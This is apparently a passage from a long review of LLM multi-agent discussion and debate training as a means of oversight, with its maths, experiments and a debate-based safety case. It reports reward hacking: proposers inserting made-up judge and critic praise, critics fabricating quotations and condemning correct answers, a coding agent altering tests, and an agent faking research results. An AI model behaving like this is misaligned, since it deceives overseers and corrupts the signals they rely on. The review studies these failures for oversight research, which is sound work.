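Corrections were much rarer on the two hardest sets, as expected. But the models' average accuracy fell only on MATH500, the easiest set, where they had many right answers to lose. A low g limits how much discussion can improve accuracy on hard problems, but whether accuracy falls also depends on how high it was at the start. The AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so their rates are based on just a few changed answers.

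In real discussions, the rates also change from round to round. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran twelve-round discussions with three models. Depending on the model, 70% to 90% of groups made no changes after the first round. Accuracy therefore tends to settle soon after the first exchange instead of reaching g / (f + g).

### If models only count answers

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that, under certain assumptions, discussion does not change a model's expected accuracy. Their mathematics works like drawing balls from an urn. Each of three models has an urn with three white balls, which stand for the right answer, and two black balls, which stand for a wrong one. A model answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so its first answer has a 60% chance of being right. It then reads all three answers, including its own, and adds a ball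 of the matching colour for each.

On average, 1.8 of the three answers are right, so the urn now holds an average of 4.8 white balls out of 8, which is still 60%. If a group sees three right answers, its share of white balls rises to 75%, and if it sees three wrong answers, the share drops to 37.5%. The average share across groups stays at 60% however many rounds follow, a property that makes the process a martingale.

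The theorem depends on the assumption that the models start with the same beliefs, all read one another's responses, speak simultaneously, and update only by counting answers. Under this assumption, a good argument has no more effect than a bad one. The theorem therefore shows what happens when models ignore the quality of arguments, and can't show that arguments are useless.

The proof also covers models that read only their own answers, and separate groups of identical models. Its conclusion can fail when each model reads only some of the others. In one of the paper's examples, three models are arranged in a line and read only their neighbours. They start with equal beliefs, and only the first gives the right answer. Their beliefs in that answer become 50%, 40% and 25%. The middle model now reads a group whose average belief, 38%, is below its own, so its belief should fall in the next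 round. When models with different beliefs all read one another, only the group's average belief stays constant, and this requires all of them to hold their beliefs equally firmly.

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on seven sets of questions. Over five rounds, the models' average accuracy changed by about one point or less on four of the sets. On formal logic it fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%, which fits the theorem poorly.

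The round-by-round figures also seem to start after the first exchange, so they may leave out the largest change. On arithmetic, the same model scored 81.4% working alone but 54.0% in the first round listed. Some of that drop may come from unfinished answers, because the experiment capped each response at 512 tokens. Batra and colleagues found that this cap cut off 28% to 50% of a newer Qwen model's responses before the final answer.

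The way answers are scored can change whether discussion or voting does better. When Choi and colleagues used an earlier program to extract answers on GSM8K, discussion scored 75.3% and a vote on the models' first answers scored 67.0%. When they told the models to put the final answer in a fixed format, discussion scored 88.7% and the vote scored 94.0%.

They also tried setting f to zero by fixing a model's answer for the rest of the discussion once it was right. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%, above the 77% from a vote on first answers. The gain shows how much losing right answers matters, but it overstates what better discussion could achieve, because a model that keeps guessing on a multiple-choice question will eventually hit the right option.

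A developer doesn't know which answers to protect, so the team tried protecting those that matched the majority. Accuracy after five rounds rose to 75%, which was better than ordinary discussion but slightly below the majority vote.

### What useful criticism adds

Real models can do more than count. After reading a solution, a model may find the faulty step and reject it even if everyone else accepts it. Liu and colleagues add this to the urn model as extra balls that represent a model's own assessment of what it has read. Under the same conditions as before, its expected accuracy then changes in each round by

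δ / (S + C),

where S is the number of balls already in the urn, C is the number added in the round, and δ measures how much more the assessment favours the right answer than the model's current belief does.

Suppose the urn starts with five balls, and each round adds three for the answers and one for the assessment. If the model is 60% sure of the right answer and its assessment is 80% in favour of it, δ is 0.2. Accuracy rises by 2.2 points in the first round. If δ stays the same, it rises by 1.5 points in the second round and 1.2 in the third, because each new ball is a smaller share of the total. If models are more easily persuaded by bad solutions than by good ones, δ is negative and accuracy falls by the same formula.

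The shrinking gain depends on beliefs becoming firmer as evidence accumulates. In the experiments, a model sees only the latest answers in each round, so evidence doesn't literally accumulate. But groups tend to stop changing their answers, which suggests that the assumption is still roughly right. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rose in the early rounds and later declined on three of their four problem sets.

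Training can change δ. The team showed models two of their own conflicting solutions to a problem and rewarded them for reaching the right answer. Before this training, one round of discussion left Qwen3-8B's average accuracy 0.6 points below that of a vote on the first answers. Afterwards, it was 4.9 points above. With the 4B model, the share of answers that went from right to wrong fell from 3.3% to 2.2%, and the share that went from wrong to right rose from 5.3% to 9.4%. Discussion used twice as many answers as the vote, so part of its lead may come from extra attempts. The change in the two rates is better evidence that models can learn to revise more selectively.

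### Votes that are no longer independent

If three models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. All three are right in 34.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in 44.1%. If the three always give the same answer, the majority vote is right only 70% of the time.

Discussion can therefore make the group less accurate even when it makes every model more accurate. If the three models talk until they agree and each is then right 75% of the time, each has gained five points but the vote has lost 3.4. In the urn example, one round leaves the average model at 60% but lowers the vote's accuracy from 64.8% to 64.2%.

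Agreement alone does not make the group less accurate, because an outnumbered model that adopts the majority's answer leaves the group's answer unchanged. The majority vote becomes less accurate only if discussion overturns more correct majorities than incorrect ones.

Batra and colleagues measured accuracy and independence using 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and when to refuse a request, 1,700 of which had a reference answer. Groups of three copies discussed each question for three rounds. For comparison, copies also revised their answers alone for the same number of rounds.

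| Result after three rounds | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy compared with a vote on first answers | +1.2 points | +0.5 points (not significant) | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers compared with solo revision | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

Discussion slightly improved accuracy but made unanimous errors more common. With Qwen, the final majority was wrong on 10.8% of questions, and all three copies agreed on the same wrong answer on 9.8% of questions. With Llama, the figures were 22.2% and 19.2%. A developer who sent only split votes to a person for review would miss most of the errors.

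To measure lost independence, the team calculated how many independent voters a group of three was worth:

3 / (1 + 2ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between whether one copy is right and whether another is. The result is 3 if errors are independent and 1 if the copies are always right or wrong together. On questions where the first answers differed, the result was only 1.02 to 1.07 voters for groups after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that had revised alone.

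Models' answers are no longer independent after discussion, so a later vote adds almost nothing to one model's answer, and agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. This doesn't fully explain falling accuracy, since accuracy didn't fall in the three-round experiment. Accuracy falls only if models also give up right answers too readily.

Accuracy may fall less if each copy reads only some of the others' answers. In the arithmetic test by Choi and colleagues, accuracy fell from 76% after two rounds to 67% after five when every copy read all the others' answers, but only from 84% to 79% when each copy read some of them.

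### Giving way to the majority

An outnumbered model has a good reason to change its answer because the majority is often right, but how often depends on the problem. Suppose three independent models each choose between two answers and split two to one. If each model is right 70% of the time on that kind of problem, the majority is right in 70% of the splits. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong in 60% of them.

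Always following the majority therefore raises accuracy on easier problems and lowers it on harder ones, as voting does in a panel of judges.

In the experiments by Batra and colleagues, groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement chose the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. When that majority was wrong, everyone agreed on its answer after discussion in 76% of cases for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama after solo revision. Wynn and colleagues likewise found that models often changed right answers to wrong ones after reading others' reasoning, and tended to agree when they should have challenged a flaw.

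Many of these changes seem to happen before the model has written any reasoning of its own. Batra and colleagues took cases where a model had changed its answer, returned to the point just after it had read the others' messages, and made it answer immediately. Qwen already gave its changed answer 65% of the time, compared with 22% when it had revised alone. The figures were 52% and 35% for Llama, and 49% and 13% for Gemma. In many cases the model is probably justifying an answer it has already chosen, so a careful-looking critique in the transcript doesn't prove that a critique caused the change.

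What the other copies write still influences which answer a model chooses. Seeing only another copy's final answer multiplied Qwen's odds of choosing that answer over its own by 1.8, while seeing only the reasoning multiplied them by 3.7. But the experiment measured persuasion, and a convincing wrong solution can have the same effect as a convincing right one.

How a message's source is described also affects whether a model adopts its answer. Batra and colleagues told models that a message came from either a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong or a poor record on similar questions. Compared with a poor record, a strong one raised the odds of adopting the answer by a factor of 1.8 for Qwen and 6.7 for Gemma. Describing the source as a professor raised the odds by factors of 1.1 and 2.2, respectively. The experiment tested stated credentials rather than a confident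 tone, so it doesn't show how much sounding confident adds to a majority's influence.

Instructions may encourage models to adopt other models' answers. The prompt that Choi and colleagues used presents those answers as advice for revising the model's own, but doesn't ask the model to check them for mistakes. In tests by Du and colleagues, models that changed their answers less readily did better.

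### Long chains of reasoning

Small chances of error add up over a long chain of reasoning, as in the 100-step argument. Discussion could catch errors along the way, or it could spread one model's error to the others.

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that discussion should become more valuable as reasoning gets longer. In their model, one copy is right on each step with probability s and needs all d steps, so it succeeds with probability sᵈ. A group of N copies succeeds with probability

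r × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]ᵈ.

The group gets through a step if at least one copy gets it right. A final model then picks out the correct answer with probability r. The table uses an invented value of 0.9 for both s and r. The last column changes only one assumption, which is that all the copies make the same mistakes.

| Steps | One copy | Three copies, independent errors | Three copies, identical errors |
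|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| 4 | 66% | 90% | 59% |
| 10 | 35% | 89% | 31% |

The predicted benefit depends entirely on the copies making errors independently. Tang and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that each copy writes its last answer separately. But by then the copies have read the same solutions, and the measurements in *Who Convinced Whom?* show that their errors have become closely linked. In the formula, the group can also combine correct steps from different copies without ever losing one, which is optimistic for models that often abandon right answers.

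They tested the prediction with Qwen2.5-32B on 900 generated mathematics problems with two to four levels of calculation. The advantage of discussion over a single answer grew with the number of levels. This is evidence against the idea that longer reasoning always makes discussion worse, but four levels is still short. They also measured the advantage as relative improvement, so a rise from 30% to 33% counts three times as much as a rise from 90% to 93%. The baseline was a single answer rather than a vote among several answers using the same compute, and the comparison doesn't show whether the later rounds helped.

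Liu and colleagues found evidence that long solutions do harm when they examined the decline on MATH500. Wrong first answers averaged 7,121 tokens, and right ones averaged 2,227. They suggest that long wrong solutions fill most of the text the models read and make them more likely to repeat the mistake. In their example, five copies had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which gives 2k + 2. One copy went on to find the coefficient of k, which the problem didn't require, and answered 2. Over the next two rounds, other copies added the same step, and more of them gave the wrong answer at greater length.

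That problem takes two lines of algebra, so the wrong solutions were long because the models had lost track of the task. Models also tend to write more on problems they find difficult, which they get wrong more often, so the length figures show a correlation but don't establish its cause. Batra and colleagues ran twelve-round discussions in which responses from Qwen and Llama grew longer between the first and eleventh rounds. The models still rarely changed their answers in the later rounds, so longer text alone was not enough to keep overturning them.

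Sending only short messages avoids filling the transcript but makes errors harder to find. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single-agent and multi-agent systems with equal reasoning budgets on questions that require combining several facts. Its debaters reasoned privately and passed on only their final answers, so a critic had no steps to check. The short summaries in Bertalanič and Fortuna's test had a similar drawback. Full solutions give a critic more to check, but they also give a wrong answer more influence, as the persuasion figures show.

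None of these results shows that length itself causes the decline. Difficulty doesn't fully explain it either, since discussion hurt Qwen3-4B on MATH500 but slightly helped it on the much harder AIME problems. To separate the effects of length and difficulty, an experimenter could write a short and a long argument for the same wrong answer to one problem, with the same flaw in both, and count how many models each version persuades. A second test would vary the number of steps while keeping each step equally easy. *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) includes generated problems with depths from 2 to 12, which would extend the comparison well beyond the four levels that Tang and colleagues tested.

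## Training models on debate verdicts

When a finished model debates an answer, a misleading rebuttal can make one verdict wrong, but training depends on what the model learns from thousands of verdicts. As in the 2018 proposal, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind keep only the proposer's first answer after training, so the later turns serve only to make the reward accurate. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as debating it teaches the proposer to answer correctly.

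Proposer accuracy is therefore the main measure of success. The earlier training runs in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* and by Arnesen and colleagues could not measure it because they assigned each debater an answer. Three projects measured it in 2026. Two trained models by reinforcement learning, and the third imitated training by choosing the best of many samples.

The DeepMind team expects developers to rely more on model judges, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for people to read quickly. Today's models would judge the next generation, while people would write the debate rules, audit the results and revise the rules. The team worries most that bad habits will spread. A coding agent that earns a higher reward by altering its tests might learn to disregard its users' intentions in other work too.

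### Mathematics problems with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed during training. On its own, it could solve about 67% of the problems. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a new model might pass the older one supervising it. The team trained on half the problems and measured accuracy on the other half.

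One model played both proposer and critic, and training in either role updated the same weights. Each player could reason privately before speaking, but the judge saw only the speeches. The judge had to rule on whether the final answer was right, even if the reasoning was poor. To train a turn, the software kept everything before it fixed, generated several versions of that turn, played each debate to the end and compared the rewards. The reward for a solution therefore depended on whether the judge accepted it after seeing a critique written in response to it.

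The team compared debate with two other sources of reward. In the judge-only runs, which are ordinary RLAIF, the judge read the solution without a critique. In another run, software gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the known one and 0 if it didn't. This run shows roughly what a perfect judge could achieve. The other runs used the known answers only to measure progress.

### A slightly higher peak and no collapse

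| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate with one critique | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Before rounding, debate scored 2.11 points higher than the judge-only runs, and true answers scored 4.67 points higher. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between judge-only and true answers. This share is rough because the true-answer figure comes from a single run. If that figure were 75.9%, the lower end of its interval, debate would have closed about two thirds of the gap.

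Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% chance that debate has the higher peak. This figure overstates the certainty, as they acknowledge, because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent. Pooling the four debate runs was reasonable because they reached similar peaks despite differing in prompt or word limit.

What happened after the peak matters more than the two points. In the judge-only runs, accuracy peaked and then fell, while the reward kept rising and the judge's MCC kept dropping. Under debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, and the MCC held steady for much longer.

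The team used the true answers to find each run's peak. A developer without them would see the judge-only reward still rising and would probably train well past the peak. The table therefore compares debate with a judge-only model stopped at its peak. Stopping late does little harm in debate training.

The team doesn't know exactly why debate's peak was higher. It guesses that the proposer went on learning mathematics for longer before persuasion became the easier way to earn reward. Debate was also slower, because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable and only half of each batch trained the solutions.

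### How the proposer fooled a judge without a critic

In the judge-only runs, the proposer learned to sound authoritative, to rely on unproved shortcuts and sometimes to declare a problem faulty. It also wrote comments as if it were the judge or a critic, although these runs had no critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

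In one of the problems, a boss adds nine letters to the top of a secretary's pile during the day, in numerical order, and the secretary types the top one whenever there is time. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the letters that remain after lunch, given that letter 8 has already been typed. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, so the order depended only on which of letters 1 to 7 were left, and it answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters are left, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, which makes 704 in total.

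After its solution, the proposer added made-up remarks in which the critic found no flaws and the judge praised the logic. The actual judge repeated the same steps, including the assumption about letter 9, and accepted the answer.

Tricks like these transfer easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, the model that learned from true answers did much better on problems it had practised than on new ones. The gap was smaller for the model that learned from the judge, and that model's reward rose on both practised and new problems. They suggest that one weakness in a judge can be exploited on almost any question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach a model a habit that affects many others.

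The team also tried to prevent reward hacking without a critic. Having the judge pick the better of two solutions sped it up, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. When the proposer had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in the ordinary judge-only runs.

### What the critic learned

With a critic present, the proposer stopped imitating the judge, though it still took shortcuts. The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about the question's wording, for example whether the numbers had to be real. These quibbles occasionally won a vote but rarely a majority.

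In one case, the method worked as intended. The problem asked for the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer's answer was about 15.86, but it depended on a boundary value that no three positive numbers can produce, and the true minimum is about 15.97. The critic explained the error in a short paragraph. The judge tried at length to find the minimum and failed, but it confirmed the objection and rejected the answer.

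Such critiques required a length limit. In early experiments without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour length, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The main runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with each extra word, but left private reasoning unlimited. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though the proposer stayed accurate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training without some restriction on the players will probably end with the critic exploiting the judge.

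A 150-word limit may be too short for explaining a subtle error. For the password code, a critic might need to describe a sequence of requests, show how the server handles each one and explain why the last one gets through. The team tested nothing between 150 words and no limit, so the study doesn't show at what length the danger begins.

Instructions to be fair had no lasting effect on the critic. One prompt called it an honest broker and instructed it to confirm correct solutions, while another instructed it to present the strongest case against every solution. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end both prompts produced the same adversarial behaviour, because the critic earned reward only when the judge rejected the answer.

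In a separate test, the team trained critics on a fixed set of solutions and used the true answers to reward them. A critic that only had to label solutions right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but one that had to persuade the frozen judge of the right verdict improved slowly. This suggests that a critic can often recognize the right verdict without being able to convince the judge, either because the judge is too hard to persuade or because its votes are too noisy for the critic to learn from.

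### When a rebuttal helped

In preliminary tests with the normal judge, a rebuttal gave no advantage over a single critique. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve a problem alone. With this weaker judge, the number of turns mattered, and the judge's MCC fell fastest with no critique, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the proposer could also reply. Proposer accuracy followed the same order.

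With the rebuttal, the weakened judge trained a proposer almost as accurate as the one the normal judge trained with a single critique. The judges' MCC declined at a similar rate in both conditions, although the weakened judge's started lower. The team infers that a judge that is often wrong may still be usable in training if its errors don't multiply as the proposer learns.

The weakened judge was easy to mislead. The critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question. A short reply can rebut such claims by pointing to the relevant text, since the judge has both the question and the solution. But the proposer also learned to use capital letters and accusations in its replies, so the extra turn improved the verdicts but not the quality of the arguments.

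The published example of a successful rebuttal is weak evidence for this explanation, because the judge might well have accepted the answer without the rebuttal. The critic only asked the judge to look carefully at a derivative, and the proposer replied, correctly, that the derivative was right. The ordering of the three conditions is better evidence, though the team calls it only tentatively encouraging.

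The team also ran training in which it told the proposer to give wrong but convincing answers. In some of these runs, it told the critic to mislead the judge too. Early on, the proposer obeyed, and its solutions sometimes revealed the deception. It later ignored the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and reached about the same peak accuracy as in runs without the instruction. This is a mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive may be much harder to retrain than one that is following a prompt.

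When the weakened judge faced a critic instructed to mislead, training did not stop the critic from making up errors or the judge from accepting them. The proposer still became about as accurate as in the runs with an ordinary critic.

### A critic with the last word

A smaller project in July 2026 also found better answers but worse verdicts. Kenton and colleagues describe its set-up as similar to their own. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B on the harder problems in MATH, with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B as judge. In the two-turn version, the proposer gave a solution and the critic responded. The four-turn version added a rebuttal and a closing speech by the critic.

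Proposer accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate did better than training on the judge alone but worse than training on true answers. With a copy of Qwen3-30B as the judge, the methods gave similar results. This is unsurprising because that judge classified solutions almost perfectly at the start.

In the four-turn version, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language without identifying a real error. It often began by agreeing with the proposer, then reversed itself in its closing speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. The stronger judge showed the same trend, but more slowly and to a lesser degree.

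These results come from a single random seed. The researchers also spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the judge-only baseline prompts, and they did not test an untrained critic. The lead over the judge-only run is therefore only a first sign that the method works, and the researchers present it that way. The critic's behaviour is better established, because they saw it with both judges and could read it directly in the transcripts.

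### Why answers can improve while verdicts get worse

In this kind of training, the model makes several attempts at the same problem and learns from those that score above average. So the reward has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it doesn't have to be high. In the invented figures below, the proposer is right on 80% of its attempts.

| Situation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge accuracy | Extra reward for being right |
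|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 30% | 78% | 0.50 |
| Critic has learned to alarm the judge | 20% | 2% | 36% | 0.18 |
| Proposer has learned to charm the judge | 98% | 96% | 79% | 0.02 |

A judge that defers to the critic is wrong about most answers, but it still rewards right answers more than wrong ones, so the proposer can keep learning, though more slowly. A judge that defers to the proposer has the highest accuracy in the table, but its verdicts carry almost no information about which answers are correct. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, likewise says that proposer accuracy can rise without any improvement in the judge, as long as the judge's signal is informative on average.

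The proposer can't learn if the critic gets the judge to reject every answer, because right and wrong answers then earn the same reward. This may have happened in the DeepMind runs without a word limit. The Qwen runs may have stopped before reaching that point, or their judge may have kept rejecting wrong answers slightly more often than right ones.

So a developer can tolerate some exploitation by the critic if they keep only the proposer's answers, but not if they also want to use the trained critic and judge to check work after training, because the judge in the second row would reject four out of five correct answers.

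### Why the two training studies differ

The DeepMind judge's MCC stayed fairly steady during debate training, while the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to problem difficulty. Qwen3-30B could already solve and judge most of the MATH problems, so it had little left to learn as proposer or critic. They think this is why the other researchers weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind team used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all of the model's weights.

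In the Qwen runs, the critic earned reward only for rejections, had no reason to be honest and always spoke last. The researchers blame these rules for the problem and expect it to occur with other models and tasks under the same rules. They suggest penalizing the critic heavily if the proposer can show that a criticism is baseless, or having simultaneous closing speeches so that nobody has the last word.

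Both explanations are plausible, but the DeepMind results suggest that the rules matter more than the difficulty of the problems. The DeepMind critic also earned reward only for rejections, and it dominated the game on hard problems too until the team limited how much it could write. The Qwen critic's limit of 768 tokens per speech allows more than 500 words of ordinary English, several times the DeepMind maximum. The difference between the judges may also have contributed, since Llama-3.1-8B is older and much smaller than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

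Speaking last does not by itself make the verdicts unreliable. In the DeepMind runs with one critique, the critic spoke last and the normal judge still performed adequately. Kenton and colleagues regard part of this advantage as useful, because the critic can tailor its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand any attack. The advantage becomes harmful when the judge reacts to the tone of the closing speech instead of checking its content. No study has yet varied the speaking order while keeping the models, problems and word limits the same.

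### Choosing the best of many samples

A training run is expensive, and its results are hard to analyze because the proposer and critic change together. Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that changes no weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This takes about 52,500 model calls and costs around $500 per question. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered yes or no to whether each solution was right, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the score.

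They could then strengthen either player by letting it choose from several candidates. Suppose a solution has two critiques, and the judge gives the solution a 70% chance of being right after one and a 20% chance after the other. The solution scores 45% on average if the critic picks at random, but 20% if the critic picks the more damaging critique. The proposer takes a random batch of its solutions and picks the one that scores highest after criticism. Larger batches stand in for more training. Each player chose from ten candidates in most of the reported comparisons.

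The main test used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming contests), ARC-AGI-1 and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean). Sonnet solved each one at least once, but in no more than 60% of its attempts.

| Task | Proposer against the judge alone | Adding a critique | Adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | More wins, fewer right answers | More accurate | More accurate still |
| ARC puzzles | About 20 points more accurate | More accurate | More accurate still |
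| Lean proofs | Vulnerable to judge hacking | More accurate | Less accurate |

On coding, the solutions the judge liked best were wrong more often than average, as DeepMind also saw late in its judge-only runs. Adding a critique reversed this. Results were similar on thirty more questions, chosen at random from those Sonnet solved only some of the time, though rebuttals helped more on the ARC puzzles. Other combinations of debaters and judges broadly followed the same pattern.

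A debate contains more text than a single solution, so Arcadia Alignment also let the proposer think longer, up to the length of the longest debate, and then present its solution to the judge without a debate. This made the proposer more accurate on all three tasks. Debate still did better on coding and the ARC puzzles, but longer thinking did better on the Lean proofs.

The rebuttal also made the judge accept more Lean proofs, although the chosen proofs were worse. This is probably because the judge couldn't run Lean. If a critic gives an input on which a program fails, the proposer can trace the program on that input and the judge can follow the trace. But if the two sides disagree about whether a theorem exists in Lean's library, the judge has to believe one of them, and the proposer speaks last. In practice a developer would run the proof checker, so this result matters mainly as a warning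 about other claims that a judge can't look up.

### Whether the critic needs training

Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, instead of using them unselected, made no detectable difference to proposer accuracy on any of the three tasks. Choosing the best rebuttals didn't help noticeably either. Arcadia Alignment concludes that a prompted critic is enough on most of these questions, but does not rule out a small benefit. Stronger selection leaves fewer samples to average, which makes the estimates noisier, and the proposer was already close to the top score on coding and the ARC puzzles once it faced a rebuttal.

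The transcripts suggest another reason. In one coding problem, a walker moves at random around a tree, and the program must compute the average number of steps until the walker has visited every point. The proposer's formula was wrong. In a weak critique, the critic tested it on a tree with two branches of length one, calculated an average of 6 steps and admitted that this matched the formula. The judge then gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated 4 steps for the same tree and declared the formula refuted, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

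Arcadia Alignment presents the stronger critique as a successful counterexample, but both critiques got the arithmetic wrong. The correct average is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach the first branch, one to return, and three more on average to reach the other branch. Selection favoured the critique whose mistake happened to count against the proposer. The verdict was right, since the formula does fail on this tree, but the same selection would also favour a false counterexample to a correct program.

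In a follow-up analysis, the researchers found that, except in coding with a rebuttal, most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over many of them, and very little from picking the harshest. The main result also relied on averaging each solution's score over its critiques, even without any selection, so some of the gain from adding a critic may come from a steadier score rather than from what the critiques contain. A real training run could use only a few critiques for each solution.

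Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, by contrast, conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. In their preliminary runs with a fixed critic, the proposer did no better than with the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. The two findings may be compatible. Choosing among 50 solutions can only select behaviour that Sonnet already shows, whereas a proposer that trains for a long time can learn what a fixed critic always overlooks. Arcadia Alignment also suspects that a stronger critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to get past an ordinary one.

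The stand-in differs from training in other ways. It treats each question separately, so it cannot show a trick spreading from one problem to the next, as the imaginary judge's comments did. The judge answered in one word, though letting it reason first changed little on the coding questions. To save money, the researchers also turned off Sonnet's private reasoning, so the judge saw the critic's search for flaws. The critic often raised several false objections before it reached a real one, and by then the judge had reason to doubt it.

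### What a further turn added

*When does debate help a weak judge?* found that removing rebuttals at test time hardly changed the verdicts. It did not settle whether rebuttals help in training, and the three projects give the first answers to that question.

| Setting | Debates compared | Last speaker in the longer debate | Effect of the longer debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, normal judge | Two turns and three | Proposer | No advantage |
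| DeepMind, weakened judge | Two turns and three | Proposer | Higher proposer accuracy, steadier verdicts |
| Qwen3-30B with Llama judge | Two turns and four | Critic | Sharp decline in verdicts during training, while proposer accuracy still rose |
| Sonnet, coding and ARC puzzles | Two turns and three | Proposer | Higher proposer accuracy |
| Sonnet, Lean proofs | Two turns and three | Proposer | Lower proposer accuracy |

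A third turn can therefore help in training, at least on some tasks and when the judge needs help. The normal DeepMind judge could solve two thirds of the problems on its own and stayed reliable with a single critique, so a rebuttal had little room to improve its verdicts. There was more room for improvement with the weakened judge and with the one-word judge on coding.

In each case where the longer debate helped, the added turn let the proposer answer a critic who would otherwise have gone unanswered. The benefit may come from restoring the balance between the players rather than from examining the problem more deeply. If so, a fourth turn that gives the critic the last word again could undo it. The four-turn Qwen debates fit that explanation, but they also gave the critic twice as many speeches, so they can't separate the effect of speaking last from the effect of speaking more.

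None of these debates had more than four turns, and none made the players narrow their dispute step by step, as in the 1,024-step calculation. All the tasks had answers that software could check. On a research plan or a legal opinion, the judge would have no calculation to use to decide when both sides sounded convincing, and the researchers would have no true answers to check whether accuracy was falling. For such tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest training a smaller proposer with a smaller judge and using a stronger model's verdicts in place of true answers.

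## What must hold before debate can be relied on to check outputs

A developer who needs help with a research plan or the password code has no known answers to compare the judge's verdicts with, so they have to decide in advance how much to trust the judge. That level of trust depends on whether the verdicts serve as a training signal, as a check on one answer, or as part of a guarantee about a whole system.

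### What each use demands

A training signal has to keep rewarding right answers more than wrong ones as the model learns which answers the judge prefers. The Qwen runs showed that such a signal can still work when many of the judge's verdicts are wrong.

Someone who checks a single answer needs to know how likely an accepted answer is to be wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the model is right on 80 problems out of 100, the judge accepts 76 right answers and four wrong ones, so 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the problems are harder and the model is right on only 40, the same judge accepts 38 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 24% are wrong. A developer therefore needs the judge's false positive rate for this kind of problem and an estimate of how often the model solves it. The theorems about debate give little direct help because, as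 *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, the human in them has a different role from someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

The most demanding use of debate is to support a guarantee about a system. The guarantee must limit the harm the system can do even if the system chooses when to make its mistakes, and must hold for as long as people use the system.

### A safety case for a research agent

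A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They worry mainly that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question that would take a person one to two weeks to answer, let it run for about 12 hours, receive something like a research paper and then reset the datacentre. A separate copy answers developers' questions but can't run code. The questions concern AI research and exclude value judgements.

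Debate training is supposed to bring the agent close to an equilibrium, where neither debater could win more often by changing its strategy. Buhl and colleagues then have to show that an agent near this equilibrium is rarely wrong, that it stays that way in use, and that its few remaining errors can't cause serious harm.

Researchers can't compare the agent's answers with the truth, so they compare debate with a hypothetical procedure in which a judge rules on every branch of the tree of arguments. Debate must reach almost the same answers as this procedure, which obfuscated arguments could prevent. The procedure's answers must also be right, and judges' mistakes could make them wrong.

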